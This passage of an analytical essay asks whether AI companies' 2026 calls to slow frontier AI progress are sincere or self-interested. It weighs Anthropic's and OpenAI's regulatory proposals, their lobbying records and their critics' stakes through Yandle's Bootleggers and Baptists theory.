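The cases prove little about whether leaders or laggards are more likely to support slower progress. If Anthropic and OpenAI both count as leaders in September 2026, leaders supported it in two of four cases (50 percent) and laggards in three of 14 (21 percent). If only Anthropic counts as the leader, the figures are one of three (33 percent) and four of 15 (27 percent). Most of the difference therefore depends on whether OpenAI is classed as a leader. The cases are also not independent, because the same six parties appear three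 times and respond to one another.

The date predicts support for a halt better than rank does. One of the six backed a halt in March 2023, none did in October 2025, and four did in September 2026. Leaders and laggards moved together, so a shared cause is more likely than a change in the rankings. Obvious candidates are the Hugging Face attack, faster progress, public alarm and upcoming share listings.

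### The choice of design

Amodei's legislative plan contains some terms that do not favour Anthropic. According to TheZvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he would leave existing liability for harm in place even for companies that obey the new rules, and would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. A large company seeking only protection might have asked Congress to shield it from both. Allowing stricter state laws could still help Anthropic against start-ups, since following 50 different state laws is another fixed cost.

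The waiting period before a new model helps build its successor could also work against Anthropic. The company's voluntary 14-day wait applies to models that advance the frontier. If Congress wrote the 60-to-90-day version the same way, it would delay the leader but not companies that were only catching up. If the rule instead covered every large improvement a company made on its own earlier models, it would bind everyone at the frontier.

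For the wider slowdown, Amodei prefers a ban on training and deployment beyond certain capability levels without suitable safeguards, according to UA.News. He also considers an alternative, limiting the compute that companies use to improve capabilities. The leading company would usually reach the capability levels first, but a company with a strong safety programme, which Anthropic believes it has, might pass them more quickly. Amodei would leave the exact levels to a regulator, so at least Anthropic would not set them itself.

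The companies' plans for inspection were easier to criticise in September. Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, told the Associated Press in *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) that they wanted to set their own terms and pick their evaluators, rather than get more oversight from CAISI, which could already test models. Stosz now works for an evaluator and would benefit from independent testing. By November Amodei was asking for tests by public agencies or licensed outsiders with the power to block a model, which is fairer. TheZvi adds that evaluators had not received the full employee-like access Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies wanted to protect their intellectual property.

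Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that gave each correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower.

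Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company that improved its models mainly through such techniques could therefore look less advanced than it was. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. Still, OpenAI promised to publish them despite their commercial value. Amodei, who leads its closest rival, welcomed the measure, which is some evidence that it does not obviously favour OpenAI.

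OpenAI did not say in its essay who would check compliance with the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them. A company that wanted to look responsible without giving up much might propose an agreement with no enforcer. So might a company that had not yet worked out the details, and Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea".

### Private records and lobbying

OpenAI has the worst record on lobbying. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores accused the industry of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills requiring outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A year before he co-wrote OpenAI's essay on limits, Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support what it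 called a "pro-AI agenda".

Bores has a stake in this dispute because he sponsored New York's AI safety law and the fund campaigned against him. OpenAI could also oppose a state audit law because it prefers a national one, and in September 2026 it called for mandatory national rules. To judge that explanation, we would need to know whether its lobbyists worked as hard for a strong federal audit requirement as they did against the state bills.

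In October, a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked. UA.News, citing Semafor, reports that one of Anthropic's top lobbyists then promised to revise the draft, including on whether federal rules would override state laws. The next month, Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum. He may have been correcting a mistake, or the leak may have forced Anthropic to give up terms that suited it better.

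Some private evidence supports the companies' sincerity. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this. NDTV also reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his equity vested, so his warning apparently cost him money. But this evidence concerns staff, and executives and investors may want something else.

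The private emails exposed in the court fight between Musk and OpenAI are more about who wanted to control OpenAI than about the pause. In 2024 OpenAI argued that Musk had supported turning it into a for-profit company under his control and now wanted its success "for himself" (Hetzner, 2024, *Sam Altman’s OpenAI comes out swinging against ‘incoherent’ and ‘frivolous’ Elon Musk*). OpenAI chose which emails to publish first. The jury did not settle the question of motive because it found that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

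### The accusers' interests

The people who make the accusations also have money or power at stake. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Sacks as an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. It does not say which of these stakes he still holds, and they would not all give him the same incentive. Rules that protected Anthropic and OpenAI could hurt Meta and xAI but help Amazon, which is a large investor in Anthropic.

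The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Meta have paid for campaigns that used the China argument. The firm funded a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Meta funded the American Edge Project, whose advertisements urged Americans to protect their "competitive edge". Regulation could hurt Andreessen Horowitz's start-ups and Meta's open models. Transformer also declares an interest, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close links with Anthropic.

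OpenAI once cited the race with China when it wanted help from the US government. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a huge project to build human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to argue for more data centres and looser copyright rules. Its support in 2026 for slower progress is therefore a real change of position, whatever caused it.

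Someone who opposes a halt because China might catch up should be willing to make other sacrifices to keep China behind, such as accepting chip controls, which hold back the laggard without slowing the leader. Nvidia, which would lose sales in China if the controls were tighter, calls them "misguided". Jensen Huang, who led the company at the time, also told Trump that AI companies could pace themselves and that there had been too much alarm. A slowdown might reduce those companies' need for Nvidia's chips.

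Sacks also prefers that Chinese AI systems run on American chips, because he thinks export controls would push China to build its own. The argument is coherent, but it is hard to reconcile with his warning that China would win if the government tested American models before release. He would need to explain why a testing requirement would help China more than the chips would.

Governments have their own reasons to make each accusation. The Trump administration wants to preserve American leadership, and AI investment has been a major source of economic growth. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, but Altman personally gave the same amount, so donors came from both sides of the later argument. Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The United States could have tested that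 claim by offering China a pause that inspectors could verify. If Beijing suspected that the Americans would not slow down themselves, it could have offered to join a pause too.

The accusers' interests do not make them wrong either. How much China would gain from an American slowdown does not depend on whether the people warning about it own Nvidia shares.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, describes how sincere and self-interested people can support the same rule. The name comes from laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they objected to drinking, and bootleggers supported them because the closures removed their legal competitors. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had noticed as a government economist that companies sometimes feared he would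 succeed in removing costly regulation.

Each group supplies something the other lacks. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) explained that the Baptists give politicians a respectable public reason to act, and the bootleggers help pay for the political effort out of their expected profits. A later review, *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), found that the pattern still explains many regulations.

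In AI, Bengio and Russell resemble the Baptists, since neither had a rival company to protect. A company that hoped rules would keep start-ups out would be a bootlegger. But one company, or even one person, can have both motives. Amodei, for example, could fear a catastrophe and also be glad if the measures against it helped Anthropic.

A company's wish to profit from a halt doesn't make AI safe, just as the bootleggers' support didn't make the Baptists wrong about alcohol. But a profit motive is a reason to read the rule closely. Yandle observed that bootleggers care more about the details than the principle. They wanted a ban on Sunday sales but not on Sunday drinking, because a drinking ban would have lost them customers.

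Two of his examples show how much the details matter. In 1977 Congress required all new coal power plants to install expensive smoke-cleaning scrubbers, even if they burned cleaner coal. Producers of dirty eastern coal benefited, while miners of cleaner western coal lost much of their advantage and electricity customers paid more. In the 1990s, restrictions to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to protect 320,000 acres of its own land, but timber prices rose so much that its quarterly profit increased by 81 percent. The owl restrictions still protected owls even though Weyerhaeuser profited, whereas the scrubber requirement made clean air more expensive than it had to be.

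Yandle's warning signs include rules that specify a technology instead of a result, and stricter standards for newcomers than for existing producers. An AI law would deserve suspicion if it required a safety method that only Anthropic used, or let established companies keep selling models that a start-up could not get approved. Amodei's support for liability is evidence against a self-interested motive. Yandle found that polluters tended to prefer statutes to lawsuits, partly because judges could be unpredictable and sometimes shut polluters down.

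The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that the AI companies are attempting regulatory capture. According to UA.News, he argues that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are wary of the industry. That makes a quiet deal harder, but Anthropic's leaked bill shows that companies still help draft the details privately.

Self-interest can also weaken a Baptist's cause. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk might use up the political will for stronger action. If he is right, the bootleggers may prefer a rule that changes very little.

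Motive matters most when an argument depends on trusting the person or company making it. Anyone can read a bill, but only Anthropic and its evaluators can examine an unreleased Claude model. If the company says such a model is dangerous enough to justify a halt, an evaluator it neither chose nor paid should check the claim.
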